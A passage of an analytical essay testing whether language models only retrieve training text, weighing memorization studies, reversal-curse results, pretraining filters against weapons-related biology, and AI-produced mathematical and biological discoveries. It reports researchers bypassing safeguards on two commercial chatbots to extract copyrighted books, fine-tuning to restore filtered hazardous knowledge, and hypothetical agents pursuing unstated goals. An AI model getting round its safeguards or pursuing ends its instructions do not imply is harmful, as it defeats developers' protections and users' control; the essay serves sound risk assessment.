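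Each of the four inferences bears on risk only if it is stated as a claim that could fail and its supporters say beforehand what would count against it. The table below gives a strong form of each inference, which rules out some behaviour altogether, and a weak form, which only limits it. The weak forms are easier to believe but less reassuring. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with a model's help than with other available sources.

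| Inference | Strong form | What would count against it | Weak form | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new hazardous knowledge | A model cannot give a dangerous method that people have not already written down. | A model gives a method that works and that experts cannot find in its training text or in print. | A model can combine known facts, but gives little uplift over a web search. | In a controlled trial, people with a model do much better at harmless stand-in tasks than people with only the web. |
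| No goals | Nothing built from a language model will pursue a goal. | An agent keeps working towards the same result and finds new routes when someone blocks the old one. | An agent pursues only the goals that its instructions give it. | An agent repeatedly works towards an end that its instructions neither state nor imply. |
| No values beyond the data | Training on a set of examples can only make a model repeat the attitudes in them. | Training on examples that express no hostility makes a model hostile on unrelated subjects. | Training can change which attitudes a model shows, but all of them come from its training text. | A model keeps a stable attitude after developers remove every text that expresses it and train again from the start. |
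| No general intelligence | Larger models and more training will not improve results on tasks unlike the training text. | Scores on newly written, private tasks keep rising from one generation of models to the next. | Models will improve, but will always do much worse on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. | The gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks of equal difficulty shrinks towards zero. |

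## How much of a model's output is retrieval

The four inferences share the premise that a language model mostly reproduces what people have already written. Arithmetic settles part of this question, and experiments provide evidence on most of the rest.

### The size of the table

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and someone types a prompt of 50 tokens, or somewhere between 25 and 40 words. A table that covers every possible prompt needs one entry for each:

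50,000⁵⁰ = 5⁵⁰ × 10²⁰⁰ ≈ 10²³⁵ entries

Like Block's table, this one needs more entries than there are particles in the universe. Most of the prompts are gibberish, which Block's programmers would have excluded. But even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point (an invented figure), 10⁵⁰ prompts would remain.

A more realistic table would list only text that people have written. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. That much text contains at most 15 trillion different stretches of 50 tokens, so it covers about one in 10³⁷ of the sensible prompts. The table would have no entry for almost any new prompt, so it would need a rule for answering from the nearest entry, and its answers would depend mostly on that rule.

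### How much a network can store

A network may not have enough capacity to store even the smaller table. To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained small networks on strings of random tokens. These strings contain no grammar or facts, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them.

Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Picking one token out of 2,048 takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string holds 64 × 11 = 704 bits. For N strings, the amount a network has memorised is

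704 × N − (bits needed to write out the N strings with the network's help)

The second term comes from the network's predictions, since a token that the network gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. If a network has learned a string perfectly, it predicts every token with near certainty, so the string takes almost no bits to encode.

As the researchers added strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (parameters are the network's adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights). One network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings.

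The networks in this experiment had at most 20 million parameters, so applying the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter to a model with a trillion is a long extrapolation. If it holds, such a model could store 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or about a quarter of a bit for each of 15 trillion training tokens. Picking one token out of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so the model would have room for about 1.5% of its training text.

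Real text is predictable, so it takes less room than this suggests. If a good compressor reduced it to 4 bits per token (an assumed figure), the share would rise to 6%. But other measurements of capacity are lower. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78. At those rates, the share stays below 2% even with compression.

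All these figures depend on how the researchers trained their networks, and better training might let a network store more. But developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, and at that size a trillion parameters could hold at most about a quarter of the compressed corpus, even if every bit stored text.

This rules out a copy of the whole corpus, but a model could still store a lot of text. Even without compression, 3.6 × 10¹² bits would hold 230 billion tokens word for word, or more than two million books of 100,000 tokens each. A model that filled all its capacity with text would have none left for anything else, but the calculation alone can't show how much of it goes to stored text.

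### A lookup table that works

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built something close to the realistic table. Their program finds the longest ending of a prompt that appears anywhere in a corpus, counts which tokens follow it there, and turns the counts into probabilities. It can match endings of any length because it searches an index of the text instead of storing a count for every sequence.

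They tested it on human-written documents, using a corpus of 360 billion tokens after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test. The program gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases. A traditional program limited to sequences of five tokens did so in 29%. When at least the last 15 tokens of the preceding text matched a passage in the corpus, the success rate was above 75%.

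The 47% figure is impressive for a program that learns nothing, and it supports the parrot view to the extent that much of what people write is formulaic. But it measures how predictable human text is from other human text, not how a language model makes its predictions. The matches were usually short, with a median of six tokens. The program was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, but poor at recalling facts.

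There is some evidence that language models do something other than lookup. Liu and colleagues compared the lookup program with Meta's Llama 2 models. On the tokens that Llama 2 predicted worst, the program was right more than 20% of the time. Combining their predictions also lowered perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, even for the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. If Llama 2 were already doing the same lookup in its weights, adding the program should have helped very little.

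### Text that comes back word for word

Models memorise some of their training text. In the standard test, a researcher gives a model a passage from that text and checks whether the next 50 tokens it produces match the original exactly.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, ran this test on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 6 billion parameters. They deliberately included many passages that are repeated often in the training text. In this sample, a model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the passages. Models also completed more passages when the training text contained more copies of them or the prompt was longer. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

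To check whether the larger models were simply better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-2, whose developers had trained it on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of the difference came from memorization. Rates were much lower on a random sample of the training text, from which the researchers estimated that at least 1% of that text could be extracted from the largest model.

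Tests with better controls show the same pattern in newer models. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training text is public, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in the training text and 5,000 from articles that appeared later. When the model had to complete only the last 10 tokens, it got 7.54% of the training passages exactly right. Judging by the later articles, it would have got 1.84% right from predictability alone, so predictability accounts for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation.

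When given the exact words that precede the last 50 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, the model reproduced those tokens for 0.74% of the training passages. It also reproduced one passage from the later articles, but that passage turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

Averages like this hide large differences between texts. Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B on whole books, using a more recent book by the same author as each baseline. They found evidence that the model had memorised more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* and a little under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but effectively none of *Killer Instinct*. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports an extraction rate of about 20% for *The Great Gatsby* in an earlier model, Llama 2 70B.

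In the figures for Llama 3.1, a passage counts as "memorised" if the model assigns it a higher probability than anything in the newer book. That probability can still be so small that random sampling would take longer than the age of the universe to produce the passage. Given 100,000 attempts at each passage, the model would reproduce about 12% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

Commercial chatbots can reproduce long passages too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books from four of these products in 2025, and had to bypass the safeguards on two of the products. The most they recovered was 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of their experiments on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less.

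Anyone who denies that these models store text has to explain the Harry Potter result, and I don't think there is another explanation.

Larger networks also need fewer repetitions to memorise a text. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the reason by training networks on random strings of 100 binary digits and replacing all the strings with new ones partway through. The networks learned the second set much faster than the first, so the earlier training had evidently taught them how to memorise. The largest one-layer network memorised some of the new strings after seeing them once.

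The network's attention layers, which combine information from different positions, identified which string it was reading, while its feed-forward layers stored the strings' content. When the researchers put the old feed-forward weights back into a network that had forgotten the first strings, it recovered some of them.

If large language models behave in the same way, size alone will let them recite rarer texts, including dangerous ones. Developers can counter this by removing duplicates from the training text. Carlini and colleagues found that OPT, a later model family trained on overlapping but deduplicated text, recited far less than GPT-Neo. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorised a smaller share of the test collection than the smallest GPT-Neo model, although other differences in the training text may explain part of that gap.

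### Copying in ordinary use

A test that prompts a model with training text measures how much of its training data a determined person can extract, not how much the model copies when someone asks it an ordinary question.

*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) compared the output of small models with their training text. Most sequences of five or more words were new, as were almost all sequences longer than six words. The models produced new short sequences less often than people did. In one comparison, 2% to 3% of the models' word pairs were new, compared with 6% in human-written text. Larger models copy more, according to *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024).

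People also repeat each other. The same work found that a quarter of the 1,000-token documents held out of a training set shared a run of 50 tokens with that set. Some overlap is therefore normal in any text, whether a person or a model wrote it.

New wording is weak evidence against retrieval, because a model that paraphrased a stored method would produce many new strings but no new information. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) distinguishes verbatim copying from content that appears in the corpus in different wording. Kambhampati's approximate retrieval could work by paraphrasing, so testing it requires tasks whose answers do not appear in the training text in any wording.

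### Familiar tasks with the details changed

One way to get such tasks is to alter well-known ones. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes two early results. Kosinski gave GPT-3 classic false-belief puzzles, in which the solver must predict where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman then changed the puzzles slightly, and performance dropped sharply even though they still required reasoning about a false belief. The second result is that GPT-4 did much worse on programming-contest problems missing from its training text than its reported results suggested.

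A drop like this gives a rough estimate of how much a model owes to memory. Let m be the share of familiar questions that it answers from memory, and let a be its success rate on questions that it can't have memorised. If it gets every memorised question right, its score on familiar questions is

s = m + (1 − m) × a, which gives m = (s − a) / (1 − a)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 80% on familiar questions and 50% on altered ones. Then m = 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. Memory could account for most of its correct answers to the familiar questions, but the model solves half of the altered ones without it. A risk assessment needs both the 30-point drop, which critics tend to quote, and the 50% score, which enthusiasts tend to quote.

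The estimate assumes that the altered questions are as hard as the originals and that a model can't answer them from memory. A model could also fail an altered puzzle because it overlooked the change, as many people do when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. They answer "two" without noticing that the name should be Noah.

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are old models. The invented-language study included newer ones and found the same decline as tasks became less familiar, but it also found a few exact answers on a very unfamiliar task.

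### Signs of computation

Morris and colleagues also trained networks on real text, after carefully removing duplicates. The networks could reproduce all of a small training set. As the set grew, the share they could reproduce fell until it almost exactly matched the share for text they had never seen. At that point, general patterns in language could explain every successful completion.

Cooper and colleagues object to using such results to argue that extraction is not evidence of memory, partly because supposedly unseen text may have near-copies in the training set. But the two sets of findings are reasonably compatible, because a famous book has many copies and quotations online, while Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates from their data.

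The networks trained on text began to improve on unseen text only when the training set outgrew their capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network that can no longer store each example separately has to share information between examples, which leads it to generalise. If they are right, limited capacity is part of the reason a model becomes less like a lookup table.

Beckmann and Queloz discuss a more dramatic change called grokking. A network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. After much more training, its performance on new examples improves abruptly, sometimes to near perfection. Measures of the network's internal complexity often fall at the same time, which suggests that it has replaced a long list of answers with a short rule. A lookup table could improve only by adding entries, which would make it more complex. Grokking shows that training can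 produce a general rule, but not how often this happens in large chatbots.

Beckmann and Queloz report that Templeton and colleagues found a pattern of activity in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern appears when the model reads about the bridge in various languages or is shown a picture of it, and it is strongest only for that bridge. Amplifying the pattern made the model bring the bridge into its answers to unrelated questions.

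A system that matched strings would not be expected to represent an English description of a bridge and a photograph of it in the same way. Still, a shared representation of a bridge falls well short of a chain of reasoning. Researchers also disagree about how reliably the method behind this result finds a model's real internal features. Beckmann and Queloz think models work very differently from human minds, with several mechanisms operating in parallel.

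### The version that is left

A weak version of the lookup-table view fits the measurements well. A model stores a good deal of its training text, especially passages that appear in it many times, and it also learns patterns, some narrow and some general. It becomes less reliable as tasks resemble its training text less.

On this view, a dangerous method that appears on thousands of web pages should be easy to extract from a model without safeguards, and one that appears in a single obscure document should be harder. A method nobody has written down should be harder still, and the model's attempts at it should contain more mistakes. The strong form of the inference about hazardous knowledge requires those attempts to always fail, and none of these measurements supports that.

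## Whether models can infer knowledge kept out of their training data

If a model only retrieves text, removing every description of a dangerous method from its training data should remove the method from the model. Developers can try this because they choose the data, but success depends partly on whether the model can piece the method together from the remaining text.

### Three senses of new knowledge

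People who argue that a model can't produce new knowledge may mean different things by "new". A fact can be published but new to the user. It can be a new combination of published facts, which several documents together imply but no single document states. Or it can be something that even the whole published record doesn't imply, such as the result of an experiment nobody has run.

| View | New to the user | New combination of published facts | New to everyone |
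|---|---|---|---|
| Exact lookup table | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Approximate retrieval | Possible | Only if the answer resembles stored text | Impossible |
| Stochastic parrot | Possible | Only by accident | Only by accident |
| Library | Possible | Possible | Impossible |

Under every view, a model can give users knowledge that is new to them, which may be a large part of what an untrained person needs to do harm. A stochastic parrot can also combine pieces of its training text into a true statement by chance, but it produces false statements in the same way and has no means of distinguishing them.

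A new combination can be hard to distinguish from something new to everyone. In mathematics, for example, every theorem follows from published axioms. A proponent of the library view could call any discovery a combination, but the view would then no longer predict that models can't make discoveries.

Researchers can test whether a model can combine information in new ways by removing a fact from its training data but leaving in the evidence for it. The model is then like a scientist whose field has published all the evidence needed to work out an answer that no one has published yet.

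### Piecing together a hidden city

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this with harmless facts in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about cities whose names were replaced with labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. Each statement gave the distance or compass direction between the hidden city and a known city, such as Sydney. No statement named the hidden city or its country, and every known city was at least 2,000 km from it.

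One distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around a known city. Two circles usually cross at two points, and a third circle identifies the right one. The researchers also shifted each distance at random by up to 200 km and then rounded it, which turned the circles into wide bands. The model therefore had to combine many statements to narrow down the location. It saw about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities.

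The researchers repeated the training ten times with different code numbers. When asked to name a hidden city, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. The models could also use what they had learned. When asked to pick a common food in the hidden city from five options, they gave the right answer a probability of 57%, even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. They did this without writing out any reasoning.

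An ordinary GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt and asked for an immediate answer. The fine-tuned models therefore seem to have worked out the cities during training rather than when asked.

There were four other tasks:

- In one, the models saw inputs and outputs of simple functions, such as 19 and 6 for "divide by 3 and round down". They could then write a correct definition of most of the simpler functions. In a separate run they also managed functions with arbitrary constants, such as x + 883.
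- In a harder version, the examples came from two functions mixed together, with no names to tell them apart. The models did poorly at identifying the pair, though better than the baseline.
- Another task used single coin flips. The models had to work out whether a coin landed on one side 70% or 80% of the time, which takes at least 122 flips to judge with 90% accuracy. All of them leaned towards 80%, but those trained on the 80% coins usually leaned further.
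- In the last task, the models learned whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even. They gave the correct hidden values an average probability of 80%, where guessing would give 50%.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four of the tasks that the researchers gave to both.

The models failed in odd ways. They defined x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. If the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 guessed Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Because of this bias toward famous cities, the researchers used famous cities in the main experiment. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences about anything dangerous, because that would take more complex reasoning. Real training data also doesn't contain thousands of tidy statements about one missing fact.

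Someone who believes in approximate retrieval could answer that the models just matched the distances to the best-known city that fits them. That may be roughly what happened, but the models still recovered the fact the researchers had left out. Matching is also a less convincing explanation for the function x + 883, because the researchers picked the constant at random.

Later work suggests that this ability is hard to separate from making things up. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied five language models and traced both correct and false inferences to the same tendency to associate concepts that appear together. The inferences are right when one concept causes the other, but often wrong otherwise. A person who got a missing step of a dangerous method this way would still have to check whether it was correct.

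### Facts that models can't reverse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". This surprisingly basic failure is the best evidence for the lookup-table view.

"The Reversal Curse" fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, but always with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest model gave the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the correct description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For facts that began with the name, the scores were 50% in the trained direction and 0% in reverse. When tested in reverse, the models gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models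 did no better in reverse, and neither did models that also saw other facts in both orders.

GPT-4 showed a similar gap on questions about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33%. This is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

Next-token prediction explains much of why models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". Training on "A is B" raises P(B | A), the probability of B after A, but the reverse question depends on P(A | B). *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the sentence never trains the model to predict A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified model, the weights that would store the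 reverse link stay at zero.

Other training methods do better. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that such methods work only if training makes the model predict A as well as B. Even then, the model seems to store "A is B" and "B is A" as separate entries. On its own, this result suggests that models store facts in something like a table.

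The experiment with functions in *Connecting the Dots* complicates this, because the models could work backwards from outputs to inputs after training on only the forward direction. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models could already invert simple functions, whereas nothing a model has already learned connects an invented composer to an invented piece of music. If they are right, a model can infer a missing fact during training when the fact fits into something it has learned well, but not when the fact is an arbitrary link between two names.

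The reversal curse also disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Given "A is B", GPT-4 easily infers "B is A". A model that looks up a fact or writes it down before answering can therefore make inferences that it failed to make in training, so the curse offers little protection against an agent with a search engine.

### Removing the text

The experiments with cities and composers add facts to a model that has already learned a lot. In 2025, two groups instead trained new models on data from which they had removed hazardous text.

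In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents about biology that could help with weapons. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase.

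The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Many of the multiple-choice questions were easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer got 46% right. So the researchers removed some questions and also ran a version in which the models never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on tests of other subjects and of common sense did not clearly drop.

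O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. This was far harder than restoring it in models whose developers had tried to suppress it after training.

But the filtered models did well when the researchers supplied the information at run time, by giving them a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer to each question. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to use them. The test was designed to be easy enough that a person without training could answer the questions after reading the summaries. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can find the right passage for a model could also read it without the model's help, so the model might provide little uplift.

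Anthropic's study had a weaker effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a small language model to find and remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then trained a new model from scratch and gave it multiple-choice questions with four options. Filtering lowered its accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because guessing gets 25%:

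1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

So two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing remained. The study found no significant loss in other subjects at this filter setting, although the mathematics results were noisy. Chen and colleagues left the effect of supplying the information at run time to future work.

The filter may have missed some of the text, or the model may have inferred some answers from harmless text. The model may also have used clues in the wording of the options, as the models in *Deep Ignorance* could. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations for the remaining advantage, and only inference would be evidence against the retrieval view.

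### Why small models can't settle it

The results in *Deep Ignorance* fit the retrieval view well. The models that never saw the facts in training didn't know them unless someone put them in the prompt. But O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got half the questions right on the original multiple-choice test, and they note that their models are weaker than other open models of similar size. A weak model would probably fail to infer the missing facts even if a stronger one could do it easily, so these results are only weak evidence about stronger models.

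The filter was also very broad. It dropped documents for containing a couple of words from a list, so it removed many harmless ones that a better model might have used to infer the rest. *Deep Ignorance* therefore removed a lot of the evidence along with the conclusions, whereas *Connecting the Dots* removed only the conclusion.

The evidence on whether filtering keeps working as models get larger is mixed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text token by token and found that filtering worked better as models grew. For their largest models, it slowed learning about medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute. But in *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) warn that larger models learn from fewer examples, so a few harmful documents that slip through a filter could be enough to teach them what it was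 meant to keep out.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, come closest to showing that models can infer knowledge kept out of their training data. They withheld the training signal for particular skills, mostly in games and artificial languages. A chess model never explicitly trained to respond to check ranked the legal replies almost as well as one that was. When they later trained models on the withheld data, the models needed only a small fraction of what an untrained model would, and this fraction shrank as the models improved. An unrelated rule of equal difficulty took much longer to learn, so a general gain in learning speed doesn't explain the small amount of data they needed. The same thing happened when they withheld a programming language from a 7-billion-parameter model.

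These findings may be compatible. In chess, the legal replies to check follow from how the pieces move, which a model learns from every game. A drug's side effects don't follow so directly from general knowledge, and somebody had to observe them. If this explains the difference, filtering should work much better on isolated facts than on skills that draw on a whole field, though a dangerous method may require both.

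To get a convincing result against the retrieval view, researchers would need to train a strong model from scratch on data that contains the evidence for certain facts but no statement of them. They would then ask about those facts with no search engine and no hints in the prompt, and let the model write out its reasoning. As a control, they would also remove some facts that can't be inferred from the remaining text and ask about those. If the model did well on the inferable facts and scored at chance on the others, leaks would be an unlikely explanation, and the model must have worked the answers out. The test could use harmless facts. If a strong model failed on both kinds, that would be much better evidence for the retrieval view than any result from a small model.

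Researchers have not settled whether strong models can infer filtered-out knowledge from real training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text that has passed a filter. O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, expects that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but will fail as models improve. Anthropic describes a newer method that stores dangerous knowledge in parts of a model that developers can switch off, but warns that some dangerous abilities might be so mixed up with general knowledge that no method can remove the abilities and keep the knowledge.

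## New discoveries and help with dangerous work

Filtering experiments test whether a model can recover something people already know. Testing whether models can produce knowledge that is new to everyone requires questions nobody can answer yet. Open problems in mathematics suit this well because a computer can check a proof that no person has seen.

### Open problems in mathematics

One early claim of this kind was a mistake. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems online, objected that "open" on his website only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had retrieved the solutions from published papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

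Bloom later helped to build a stricter test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Bloom chose 68 problems that he considered difficult and significant from the 652 still unsolved on his website. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem and can spend at most $300 and 72 hours on each. It can use mathematical software and an offline collection of papers, but not the internet.

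Epoch AI ran five models on the 68 problems. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, at a cost of $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. In less systematic attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

A score of 3% is low, but the strong claim that models can't find anything new predicts a score of zero. The models are unlikely to have read the answers. None had training text from later than June 2026, and nobody knew a solution to any of the problems until August at the earliest, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A forgotten paper might still contain a solution, as happened in 2025, but that is less likely for these problems, which Bloom selected because other mathematicians would care about them.

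A stochastic parrot could in principle stumble on a proof, but the repeated attempts make luck a poor explanation. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, while 172 attempts on problems outside the five got nowhere. Overall it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had that same chance, the probability of six successes in six attempts on one problem would be

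(14 / 192)⁶ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

or about one in seven million. The problems differ in difficulty, of course, but a system that reliably solves the easier ones isn't succeeding by accident.

Astra could also run Lean while it worked, so it could test a draft and discard it if it failed. There are far too many possible proofs for a filter to find a correct one among random drafts on a budget of $300, so the drafts must have been fairly good to begin with. This counts against describing the result as a parrot with a good filter. For a risk assessment, it makes little difference whether the success came from the model or the checker, because agents come with tools.

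The test may understate what models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. The proof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had put into Lean's library.

Company announcements have the opposite problem, because companies select their successes. In August OpenAI published ten further results, which it said had cost less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Experts also told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A result can be new even if its main ideas are not, as in much human mathematics.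 But a model that depends on recent ideas will make fewer discoveries in fields where nobody has published any.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it has not made public. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. By the end of the month people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's set, and many of those 17 solutions were in this release.

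Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a mathematician still has to check whether that statement matches the original problem and whether the result matters.

People still have to read the other results to check them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts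 if a stranger had emailed them to him. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results.

A few correct proofs of open problems are enough to refute the strong claim, despite these errors. The errors matter more for anyone who wants to use a model's discoveries in a field without a proof checker. A wrong proof wastes some of a mathematician's time, but a wrong step in a laboratory method can waste months, and the person using it may never find out which step was wrong.

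### A disputed enzyme

Biology has nothing like Lean, and a dispute that began in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model discovered a biological result or retrieved it. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes.

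About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching public databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20. Goel (2026) explains in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that the enzyme in the announced system was already known, and that the new part was a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside it, together with a partner gene. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

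Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. He had shared drafts of his dissertation with Claude.

Biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre worried that his material had been used to train later models, but he did not claim to have proof. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he said that his group first saw the enzymes in 2022 and found the related RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, by analysing the same experimental data that Claude later found.

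The match has at least three possible explanations. Claude may have learned of the system from Mestre's drafts, Anthropic's biologists may have steered the search, or the agents may have found the system independently. Mestre thinks human direction is more plausible than training on his work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

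The match alone is weak evidence for a leak. The repeats are in the public DNA sequences, so anyone who examines the right stretch carefully should find them. An independent discovery would match Mestre's work about as well as a copied one.

Evidence about how the agents reached the result is more useful. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations and says that its biology team has no access to them. If both claims are true, the result didn't come from those conversations, although outsiders can't easily check. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that the instructions did not mention repeats. One agent sent another to examine the DNA next to an unusual group of enzymes, and the second agent noticed the pattern while reading the raw letters. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps and compared them with known systems.

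This record makes it unlikely that the second agent simply recited a stored description. It is weaker evidence about why the first agent chose that stretch of DNA, a choice that a partly memorized draft or a hint from a biologist could have influenced.

Anthropic could test for the leak by asking the same model about these enzymes without giving it the database. If the model described the repeats or the partner gene, it must have learned about them in training. The company could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded his drafts. Any detail in the model's output that appears in the drafts but not in the DNA, such as a private name or a mistake, would also suggest a leak. No one seems to have published results from tests like these.

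A leak would support the retrieval view, but it would also mean that a model can pass on work that researchers had chosen not to publish, which is a serious problem if the work is dangerous.

### Flaws that nobody has reported

Software security provides a cleaner test. Suppose a program has contained a mistake for ten years, unnoticed. A model may have seen the program's code in training, but its training data didn't identify the code as unsafe. To find the mistake, the model has to work out that the program will do something its programmers didn't intend. Running the program then shows whether the model was right.

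A critic can reply that most flaws belong to familiar types, so a model might find a new one by its resemblance to published examples. That may often be true, and many human experts work the same way. This approximate retrieval is enough to do damage, because an attacker only needs a flaw that the defenders don't know about, even one of a familiar type. Somebody may have already found the flaw and kept it secret, but then the model still couldn't have looked it up.

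In the summer of 2026 Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find weaknesses in cryptography, the methods that keep messages and payments secret. Willison reports that the company spent $100,000 on the work and told the model it was not interested in easy findings.

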